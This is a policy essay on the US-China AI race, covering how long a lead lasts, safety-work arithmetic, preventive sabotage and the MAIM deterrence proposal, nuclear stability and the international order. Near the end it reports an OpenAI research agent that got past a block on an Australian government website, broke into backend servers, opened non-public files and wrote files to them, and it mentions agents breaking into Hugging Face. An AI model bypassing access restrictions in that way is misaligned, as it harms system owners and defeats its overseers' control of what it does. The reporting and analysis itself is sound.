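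Such an advantage would also threaten Americans. The few people in control of the system could overpower other Americans as easily as they could overpower foreign armies, and Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. Courts, elections and a free press are good reasons to trust the United States more than China with an ordinary lead, but they are less reassuring if the government, or a company, no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A race would increase the danger because it would favour speed and secrecy over public oversight.

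### How a lead can disappear

Spies could steal the leader's best model. *Against Racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects against the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4. Katzke and Futerman add that good security creates another risk, because a rival that can't keep pace by spying may use force to stop the project.

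A country that steals a model doesn't get the data centres behind it. It still needs chips to run and improve the model, and it has to steal again when the next one appears. Chhabra (2025), presenting Anthropic's view to the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Theft would then erase much of the US lead in knowledge, but little of its lead in how many AI systems it could run.

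Distillation can also shrink a lead. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government might have known about the extraction.

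Chinese laboratories' copying of American models weakens the case against a pause. Anthropic says that these laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation. If that is right, an American pause would slow China too, because its laboratories would have no new, better American models to copy. A month's pause would then shorten the American lead by less than a month.

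The US government also wants to give some of its technology away. In September Bessent told Congress that America needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He also wanted to keep the large laboratories from controlling regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Publishing a year-old model would reduce the US lead only slightly, but publishing a frontier model would give China the same capabilities that day.

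### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

There are few good examples of a developer using its lead to make AI safer. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when it was well ahead of its competitors. Later that year, it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against Racing to AGI* cites a report that it never kept the promise. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is a better example, since the company gave up sales to give defenders a head start. But Anthropic held back a product, which is easier than holding back the research for the next one.

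A country's lead also differs from a company's. An American company that paused would fall behind its American rivals first, so it could use the national lead only if they slowed down too, which would probably take an agreement or a law.

The US government has shown little interest in either. The White House accord leaves companies free to set their own speed. Bessent has spoken of an "optimal growth rate" that takes both innovation and safety into account, but he considers China getting ahead a bigger risk than the safety problems people worry about. A government that thinks this way will try to keep its lead and may never see a good time to use it to make AI safer.

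### A four-month lead and a year of safety work

Suppose the United States reaches a dangerous level of capability four months before China would, and that it takes twelve months to make such a system safe. If the United States waits and China doesn't, China gets there with eight months of the safety work still to do. To cover those eight months, the United States needs a wider lead, an agreement that China will wait too, or a willingness to accept the risk. Different assumptions give very different results:

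| Assumption | Lead (months) | Safety work (months) | Months left to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Lead at the top of most 2026 estimates | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Low end of the lead Anthropic thinks possible | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| High end of the lead Anthropic thinks possible | 24 | 12 | None, with 12 to spare |
| China advances at half speed during the wait | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| China steals the model immediately | 0 | 12 | 12 |
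| Safety work is easier than expected | 4 | 3 | None, with 1 to spare |
| Safety work takes three years | 4 | 36 | 32 |

Nobody knows how long the safety work would take, and this matters more than the exact length of the lead. Even a 24-month lead would be a year too short if the work took three years. In most of these cases, the United States would also use up its whole lead, so to finish three months ahead of China, it would need a lead three months longer.

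How the United States widens its lead also matters. If chip controls delay China by eight months, safety researchers have eight more months before China reaches the dangerous level. If the United States speeds up by eight months instead, its lead grows, but China still arrives on the same date and researchers get no extra time before then. Speeding up helps them only if they need the dangerous system itself to make progress, which some supporters of racing believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that speeding up leaves less time to work with the systems at each earlier level.

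Suppose that launching an AI system without any safety work carries a 12% risk of losing control, and that each month of safety work removes one percentage point. If the United States accepts some risk and launches after four months of work, its risk is 8%. If China also launches its own system without any safety work, the chance that at least one country loses control is 1 − 0.92 × 0.88, or about 19%. If the United States instead finishes its safety work before launching, only the Chinese launch is dangerous, and the risk is 12%.

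Launching first therefore makes a loss of control more likely, unless the American system can protect against the Chinese one. To make launching first as safe as waiting, the American system would have to reduce the risk from China's launch by almost two-thirds. If it gave the United States a decisive advantage, it could prevent the Chinese launch, and launching at 8% would be safer than waiting. Waiting would also leave China with the stronger system for eight months, and these figures don't include any harm China might do with it.

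### What each side has to believe

The safety case for an American lead holds only if China would keep developing AI during an American pause and would be clearly more careless or more dangerous with the result. The lead would also have to survive theft and copying and last long enough for the safety work. Finally, Washington would have to make American companies use that time for it, which is the condition with the least evidence.

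Opponents of racing are right if China would probably hold back when the United States did, or if the safety work would take much longer than any realistic lead. If that work would take several years, even a very wide lead couldn't replace an agreement. The case against racing is also stronger if any country that rushed to build superintelligence would probably lose control of it, because then it matters much less who builds it first.

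The case for chip controls doesn't depend on settling all of these questions. If the controls slow China's AI development more than they spur it, they give safety researchers more time, even if the United States never speeds up. But they also make it harder to persuade China to wait, which matters most if the safety work takes a long time.

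## How an AI race could lead to sabotage or war

A country that is falling behind in AI could sabotage the leader's projects, or start a war while it still had a chance of winning one. Fear alone could cause this, even if neither country had wanted to attack the other.

### The security dilemma

According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If a state buys tanks to defend its border, its neighbour can't be sure they aren't meant for an invasion. The neighbour buys tanks too, and both states are less safe than before.

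Defensive and offensive uses of AI are very hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers five views of where this could lead. Sarah Kreps points out that rivals can count each other's missiles, but much progress in AI is in data and private code that outsiders can't see. Rendall and colleagues add that two countries might therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its military computers.

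But many arms races end without a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, says that AI competition would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new reason to attack and they decided that attacking was worth the risk.

### When attacking looks better than waiting

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming too dangerous later. Suppose country A fears that country B will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Let p be the chance of this if A waits, and L the loss A would suffer. Waiting then costs A pL on average. Attacking costs C, which includes the expected damage from retaliation, and stops B with probability s. If the attack fails, A still faces the original danger, so its expected loss from attacking is C + (1 − s)pL. Attacking is better when

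spL > C.

The numbers in the next table are invented. L is 100. Cyber sabotage costs 2 and works 30% of the time, while a missile strike on B's data centres costs 60 and works 80% of the time.

| A's expected loss | If B has a 20% chance of dominating | If B has a 90% chance of dominating |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 90 |
| Cyber sabotage | 16 | 65 |
| Missile strike | 64 | 78 |

If p is 20%, sabotage is A's best option, and a missile strike would be much worse than doing nothing. If p is 90%, sabotage is still the best first move. But if it fails and the danger remains as great, A fires missiles, because it can expect to lose 78 by firing them and 90 by waiting. Sabotage is better than waiting when p is above about 7%, and a missile strike is better than waiting when p is above 75%.

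The example assumes that a successful attack ends the danger, but B might rebuild in a better protected place, and an attack that gains A only a year or two is worth much less. A also has other options, such as stealing B's model or rushing out an unfinished system of its own. The Lowy Institute commentary calls such a rushed launch "preemption", although it involves no attack.

### How much depends on what leaders believe

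Nobody can measure p, so A's choice depends on what its leaders believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper's answer is that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter adds that experts who convince politicians that AGI would change everything may get them to take its dangers seriously, but may also give them a reason to attack.

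Rendall and colleagues think most politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Mueller mentions that China might instead let the Americans go first, then copy them cheaply, and so have little reason to attack.

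Exercises with human players give some idea of how people might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought being first brought a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. In a strategy game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. These exercises show that players find an attack conceivable, but not how likely one is, because the players' decisions don't kill anyone and the designers choose the scenario.

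RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* examines the same problem with game theory. In its first model, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The situation becomes more unstable with each addition to the model: powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Repeated play usually discourages cheating because players can punish it later. It probably doesn't help here because one breakthrough could decide the contest, leaving the loser unable to punish anyone. Readers who doubt that a breakthrough would be so decisive have less reason to accept the result.

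### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. It works in four steps:

1. Each state spies on its rivals' AI projects to see whether any of them is trying to build a superintelligence that could dominate other states or escape control.
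2. If a state finds such a project, it sabotages it secretly. An insider might tamper with the training data, for example, or hackers might degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints.
3. If secret sabotage isn't enough, the state attacks openly over computer networks, for instance by disabling a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. As a last resort, it bombs the data centres or threatens other targets.

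If every state expects this response, none should start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also suggest ways to make the standoff safer, such as building data centres far from cities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance, and letting rivals check that a project is harmless.

The threat of sabotage could be strong even if each attack was unreliable, because an attacker can try again. A single attempt with a 30% chance of success wouldn't deter many governments, but five independent attempts with the same odds would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the defender doesn't learn from the attempts and fix the weaknesses they exposed.

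### Objections to MAIM

Progress in AI is hard to observe, so a state would often act on a false alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies identify 90% of the real bids and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects. Of the roughly 14 projects they flag, 4.5, or 32%, are real bids. If every real bid would succeed when left alone, a 32% chance that a flagged project is real is far too low to justify a missile strike in the earlier example, but easily high enough to justify sabotage. States that followed this calculation would mostly sabotage harmless projects, and the victims would have good reason to retaliate.

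Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote an early critique, which one of them restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat of attack is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold for attacking. A new data centre could be used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions, and because AI improves gradually, it would be hard to say which model justified an attack. A government that set the threshold early would be threatening war over ordinary business, but if it waited longer it might lose its chance to act.

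Sabotage may also achieve too little. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change the features that have limited them, to varying degrees, so past disappointments are an uncertain guide. Rendall and colleagues cite differing views on whether cyberattacks would be enough, from Hendrycks and colleagues, the three RAND researchers, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Abecassis has proposed changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in an essay that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

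Better security could make deterrence less stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on cheap, limited attacks, which companies have strong reasons to protect themselves against. *Against Racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and would be dangerously unstable. In the example, this would remove the middle row of the table. A would wait as long as p was below 75%, but above that it could stop B only through an act of war.

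Escalation could also begin by mistake. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government might well have mistaken the attack for American sabotage, and the US government would have found it hard to prove otherwise.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could make those threats less dangerous. This is a good reply to critics who would prefer a world without sabotage, which may not be possible, but a weaker one to those who doubt that the threats would deter anyone. States may be tempted to sabotage a rival even if doing so doesn't stop the race, in which case they would face attacks as well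 as the race.

### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack, which correspond to the quantities in the formula. A country can protect or hide its AI facilities, which lowers s. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises C. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by being more open or sharing technology, which lowers p or L.

Retaliation is a weak threat against secret sabotage, because a country that doesn't know who attacked it doesn't know whom to punish. Protection can work even when the attacker is unknown, but it could lead a determined rival to use missiles instead of hacking. Reassurance is the only one of the three methods that also reduces the rival's fear, though it would require a significant sacrifice from a country that had gained its lead partly by restricting access to technology.

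In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They want AI infrastructure that can survive attacks, and defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that was confident it could survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader, so this approach would probably work best if the leader and its rival both adopted it.

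### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

How much a country would lose by coming second in an AI race depends partly on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. In his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that they would. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run. A much richer country can lose if it cares less about the outcome.

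To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either an almost perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody can test together. If the enemy has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Even at 99.9% for each weapon, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives.

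The other side could make the task harder still by using decoys, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks, or keeping submarines in inland lakes. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country. Fearon notes that worry about American missile defences appears to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

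If he is right, a state loses less by being overtaken in AI. Suppose L in the earlier example falls from 100 to 40. A missile strike would then never be worthwhile, because even if B were certain to dominate, the strike would save the attacker an expected loss of only 32 while causing it a loss of 60. Sabotage would still be better than waiting whenever p was above about 17%. Nuclear deterrence could therefore prevent open war over AI but leave sabotage tempting.

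Fearon's argument is stronger over decades than over months, because hiding submarines or rebuilding control systems takes time. A sudden advance in AI could leave a country exposed until it finished this work. He accepts that some countermeasures could be dangerous, and smuggled bombs certainly would be. He also thinks even small improvements in first-strike ability could make both sides more afraid in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons, and that a danger can be real even if nobody can yet say what form it would take.

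### Faster military decisions

Military AI could also cause a war unrelated to any attempt to build AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. If one side can respond to a threat in five minutes, the other side will feel it can't spend an hour deciding. Commanders under such pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

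*Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons on both sides escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it. Nuclear forces are the most worrying case. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, which Rendall and colleagues think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite Kenneth Payne's argument that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that expected everyone to behave rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

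Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. Liao, despite his worries, also says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war. But the historical evidence comes mostly from a time when people had to order each attack, so it is less reassuring about forces that can respond on their own. Requiring human approval, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to do, helps only if the human has enough time and information to say no. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) therefore recommends measures such as independent reviews, records of what the systems did and tests of how people actually use them.

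### Taiwan

Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, and a war over the island could break out even without competition over AI. But TSMC's factories there make most of the chips that the American lead in AI depends on, which gives the United States and China another reason to care who controls Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make it more likely that a crisis over the island would turn into a war.

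China would probably gain little by capturing TSMC's factories in Taiwan, since they need Dutch machines and other foreign supplies to keep running. It could gain more by destroying them. Both countries would lose chips, but China's AI companies already have to do without most of TSMC's best ones, so American companies would lose far more. American export controls have thus weakened one of Beijing's reasons for keeping the factories safe. But a war would harm China much more than a few years of American progress in AI would, so Beijing wouldn't necessarily start one to destroy the factories.

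AI could also affect who would win a war. Fearon says that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. Fear of hidden cyberattacks could also discourage war slightly, since a general who doesn't know which systems the enemy has broken into can't be confident that a complicated invasion will work.

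### Whether faster progress would be safer

Kreps considers the long period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. During that period, governments know that something powerful may be coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, so they are more likely to miscalculate. She thinks AGI could reduce misunderstandings by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. She therefore argues that faster development could be safer, provided governments can see enough of each other's progress. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself a danger because it encourages competitors to neglect safety and makes international crises likely.

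The disagreement over whether it is safer to get through the uncertain period faster depends on how much hurrying would raise the yearly risk of war. In a hypothetical case where the chance of war through miscalculation is 1% a year, the total risk is about 18% over twenty years and about 5% over five. But if hurrying raises the yearly risk to 4%, the total over five years is about the same as over twenty years at 1%.

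A fast race could well raise the yearly risk, since rivals would have less time to check frightening reports and more reason to think they must act at once. It also gives each side a reason to hide its progress. Kreps partly recognises this when she says that a country that was open while its rival stayed secret could put itself at a disadvantage. Her argument therefore supports openness more than it supports speed. If governments could see one another's progress, much of the dangerous uncertainty would disappear even if AGI took decades.

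### Which dangers require superintelligence

A preventive attack on an AI project depends on leaders believing that a rival is about to build something decisive and that they can stop it, whether or not superintelligence is possible. Convincing evidence that superintelligence was impossible would remove the main reason for such an attack, and evidence that it was a few months away would make one much more likely.

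People who expect AI to develop slowly have good reason to worry less about preventive attacks on data centres, but not much less about a war in which commanders get bad advice from ordinary AI and have too little time to question it. Destroying all of a major power's nuclear weapons in one strike would probably require superintelligence, if it is possible at all, but better sensors and software would be enough to make that power nervous about its submarines. Armed forces can already delegate decisions to systems far less capable than AGI, and TSMC's chips are already valuable enough to affect a crisis over Taiwan.

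## What it would mean to erode the international order

A war between the United States and China would wreck many of the rules that govern how states deal with one another. Competition over AI could also damage those rules in peacetime, for example if governments stopped using shared institutions, or if companies made decisions that governments used to make. People who warn about this often call it an erosion of the international order, but they mean different things by "order" and "erosion".

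### Three definitions of order

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the Australian scholar Hedley Bull defined international order as a pattern of activity that sustains the basic goals of a society of states. These goals include each state's independence, limits on violence, the keeping of promises and secure possession of property. States can achieve them without a world government, through institutions that Bull saw as mostly habits, such as diplomacy, international law and the great powers' management of their relations.

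The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry defined order in *After Victory* (2001) as the governing arrangements among a group of states, including their fundamental rules, principles and institutions. He studied what the winners of major wars did with their power. After 1945 the United States limited its own power through common institutions, and weaker states accepted its leadership partly because they no longer had to fear arbitrary treatment. On this account, an order is at risk when its leading state stops accepting such limits.

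John Mearsheimer, another American political scientist, is more cynical. His 2019 article *Bound to Fail* defines an order as an organised group of international institutions that help govern relations among its members. He argues that the great powers write the rules and ignore them when their vital interests are at stake. He distinguishes an international order, which includes all the great powers, from bounded orders, which have limited membership. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each led a bounded order and shared a thin international order that was useful for arms control. He expected the United States and China to end up in a similar position.

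A US refusal to join a new AI institution would be a bad sign on Ikenberry's account of international order, but normal behaviour on Mearsheimer's. On Bull's account, it would matter only if states also became less willing to keep their promises or respect one another's independence.

### Power shifts, new rules and lost rules

If China overtook the United States in AI and both countries kept to the same rules on trade, diplomacy and war, the international order would survive with a new leading power. States can also replace one rule with another. In 1982 they agreed on a law of the sea that gave coastal states rights over fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Foreign fleets lost access to waters they had fished for generations, but states still had a common rule to follow.

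At the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, the trade rules remain in place, but a country can escape the consequences of breaking them. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few were left to hear a case. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal to a court that has no judges, which leaves the ruling against it without force. Some members, including China and the European Union, have agreed on a substitute among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

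Only a loss of this kind is erosion. People easily confuse it with a shift in power, because a country losing influence has an interest in describing its decline as the collapse of order. A rule must also exist before it can erode. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may be, so a failure to agree on one leaves a dangerous gap but does not erode the existing order.

### Governments that go around common institutions

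One way AI rivalry might erode the order is by giving the great powers a reason to avoid institutions in which others could restrain them. Their behaviour at the main AI summits since 2023 has been inconsistent:

| Summit | Who signed | Which leading AI countries declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
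| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None |

None of these texts is binding, so signing one shows little commitment and refusing to sign breaks no rule. The Trump administration refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later, so the United States has not been steadily retreating.

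In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel to review the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss it. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's 40 members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its central warning, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), was that clear evidence about the dangers of AI might arrive too late for governments to act on it.

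The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and growth. Neither the Dialogue nor the UN's scientific panel can make rules. The panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, because they thought this would politicise its scientific work. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

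On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global rules an enormous risk, 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026) reports.

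There is a good case for Trump's position. The UN panel found that about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. A UN rule on frontier AI would therefore mainly restrain American companies, while most of the governments voting for it would give up nothing. They might also be unable to check whether China obeyed it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants every country to have a say because the technology will affect all of them. That is a strong reason to consult other countries and to set rules on harm that reaches their territory, but a weaker reason to give 193 governments control over how fast two of them develop AI.

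China has meanwhile built its own institution. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) cites the Chinese outlet Caixin, which describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese proposal. The founding agreement also refers to the purposes of the UN Charter.

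It is too early to tell whether WAICO will compete with the UN. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, which would hardly weaken shared institutions. WAICO would be a real rival to the UN if its members adopted its safety standards and refused to discuss any others.

States have always formed clubs and avoided forums where they expected to lose, so none of this is new. The American refusal matters most on Ikenberry's account, because the United States has most of the computing power and is rejecting limits in advance. So far, though, the refusal has done more to prevent new rules than to destroy old ones.

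### Trade and technology in rival blocs

The United States has also formed a club, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department said at the time that the initiative wasn't meant to isolate any one country, but KBS World's *Pax Silica*, from South Korea's public broadcaster, presents it as an attempt to counter China. By the end of June 2026, the initiative had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU itself.

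On 15 November the United States signed a further declaration in San Francisco with nine of the other participants: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which they agree on what counts as sensitive technology, plan five working groups and state their intention to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Asked about the agreement, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

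The United States and China offer other countries different things. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the two countries' 2025 AI plans, one contributor thinks China treats AI as infrastructure under state control, while the United States treats it as an economic engine and a basis for alliances. Just Security, a law and policy site, compares the same plans and finds that China presents itself as a champion of multilateral cooperation in direct opposition to American export controls, but that the two countries' policies are becoming more alike in important respects.

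Many governments are trying to work with both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at its summit of 25–26 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. The United Arab Emirates attended the launch of Pax Silica without signing, but signed the San Francisco declaration eleven months later. It has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington because it needs American licences to import Nvidia's best chips. The Emirati news agency WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) describes the purpose as security, innovation and growth and doesn't mention China.

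Countries can mix suppliers most easily in software. A hospital in Jakarta can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips and keep using its copy if relations with Beijing deteriorate. It could lose access to a closed American model overnight, so a government that fears dependence may prefer an open-weight model even if a closed one is better. Countries have less freedom with chips, because buyers need new ones every few years and the seller's government can stop the next delivery.

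Joining a bloc doesn't guarantee good treatment. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November, and the next day Washington included it among the five countries that need licences for advanced chips under its new rule. Brazil and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO, are also among the five, so Washington doesn't seem to have chosen the five by bloc membership.

An international order can survive rival blocs. The Cold War blocs traded little with each other, but their leaders still signed arms control treaties and kept embassies in each other's capitals. Today's groupings are much looser. Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, and Kazakhstan can belong to both sides. Rival blocs would damage the order more if joining one meant breaking promises to members of the other, or if outsiders could no longer make their own choices. The November chip rule comes close to taking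 away outsiders' choices. A Malaysian data centre now needs permission from Washington to rent a large number of American chips to a Chinese company, even if both are obeying Malaysian law.

### Companies that decide for other countries

In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. Two weeks later, presidents, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and others joined a new AI for Good Global Commission. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, contrasts the G7 lunch with the UN's scientific panel in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She thinks public rules need a shared scientific basis that no small group controls.

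Decisions that companies take alone are better evidence of a transfer of power than a lunch, because governments consult companies about most things. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, it chose who would get the first chance to repair their software. A government would once have expected to decide which hospitals, banks and power stations to protect first. Foreign governments had even less influence over Anthropic's choice than the American government did.

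However, states still have power over AI companies, and the claim that companies are replacing them goes too far. The American government decides where Nvidia may sell its chips, and Hegseth was able to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk when it refused to drop two limits on military use. In June Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. In 1977 Bull considered whether multinational companies and other bodies might come to share authority with states, as popes and emperors did with medieval kings. He doubted that states were in decline, and the American government's treatment of its AI companies supports his view.

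Company power threatens the leading states less than it threatens the independence of other states, because most states have no frontier AI developer within their jurisdiction. OpenAI has to obey American law. Australia can summon its executives, fine it or ban its products, but cannot easily send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has warned that the country cannot outsource its sovereignty to foreign technology companies, according to an expert comment published by Scimex.

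### The break-in at an Australian government website

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an AI agent could research public spending on medicine. The agent looked for figures on a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. When the site blocked access to some of the information, the agent bypassed the restriction and got into the computers behind the site. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

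Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that the hack could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The damage appears to have been small. The non-public material the agent accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI and the Australian government said they had found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Three other Australian public bodies may also have been affected.

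The delay angered Australian ministers at least as much as the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the system | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the break-in during a review of its models' behaviour | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for reporting security flaws | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 89 |

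OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the intrusion and notifying Australia "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company can report a suspected break-in before it understands every detail, though checking facts for a few days is sensible. The Australian government was slow too. It hadn't noticed the intrusion itself, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. Even if OpenAI had told Australia on the day it found out, the warning would have come 54 days late. A duty to report promptly would have shortened the wait by at most 30 days, so a duty to monitor agents during tests might have helped more.

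Several international rules are relevant to this case, but none fits it well. States generally accept that they should respect one another's sovereignty, which can rule out breaking into another government's computers. However, a company's act normally counts as its government's only if the government directed or controlled it, and nothing public suggests that the US government did. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. But there is no public evidence that the US government knew about the break-in at the time, and governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks.

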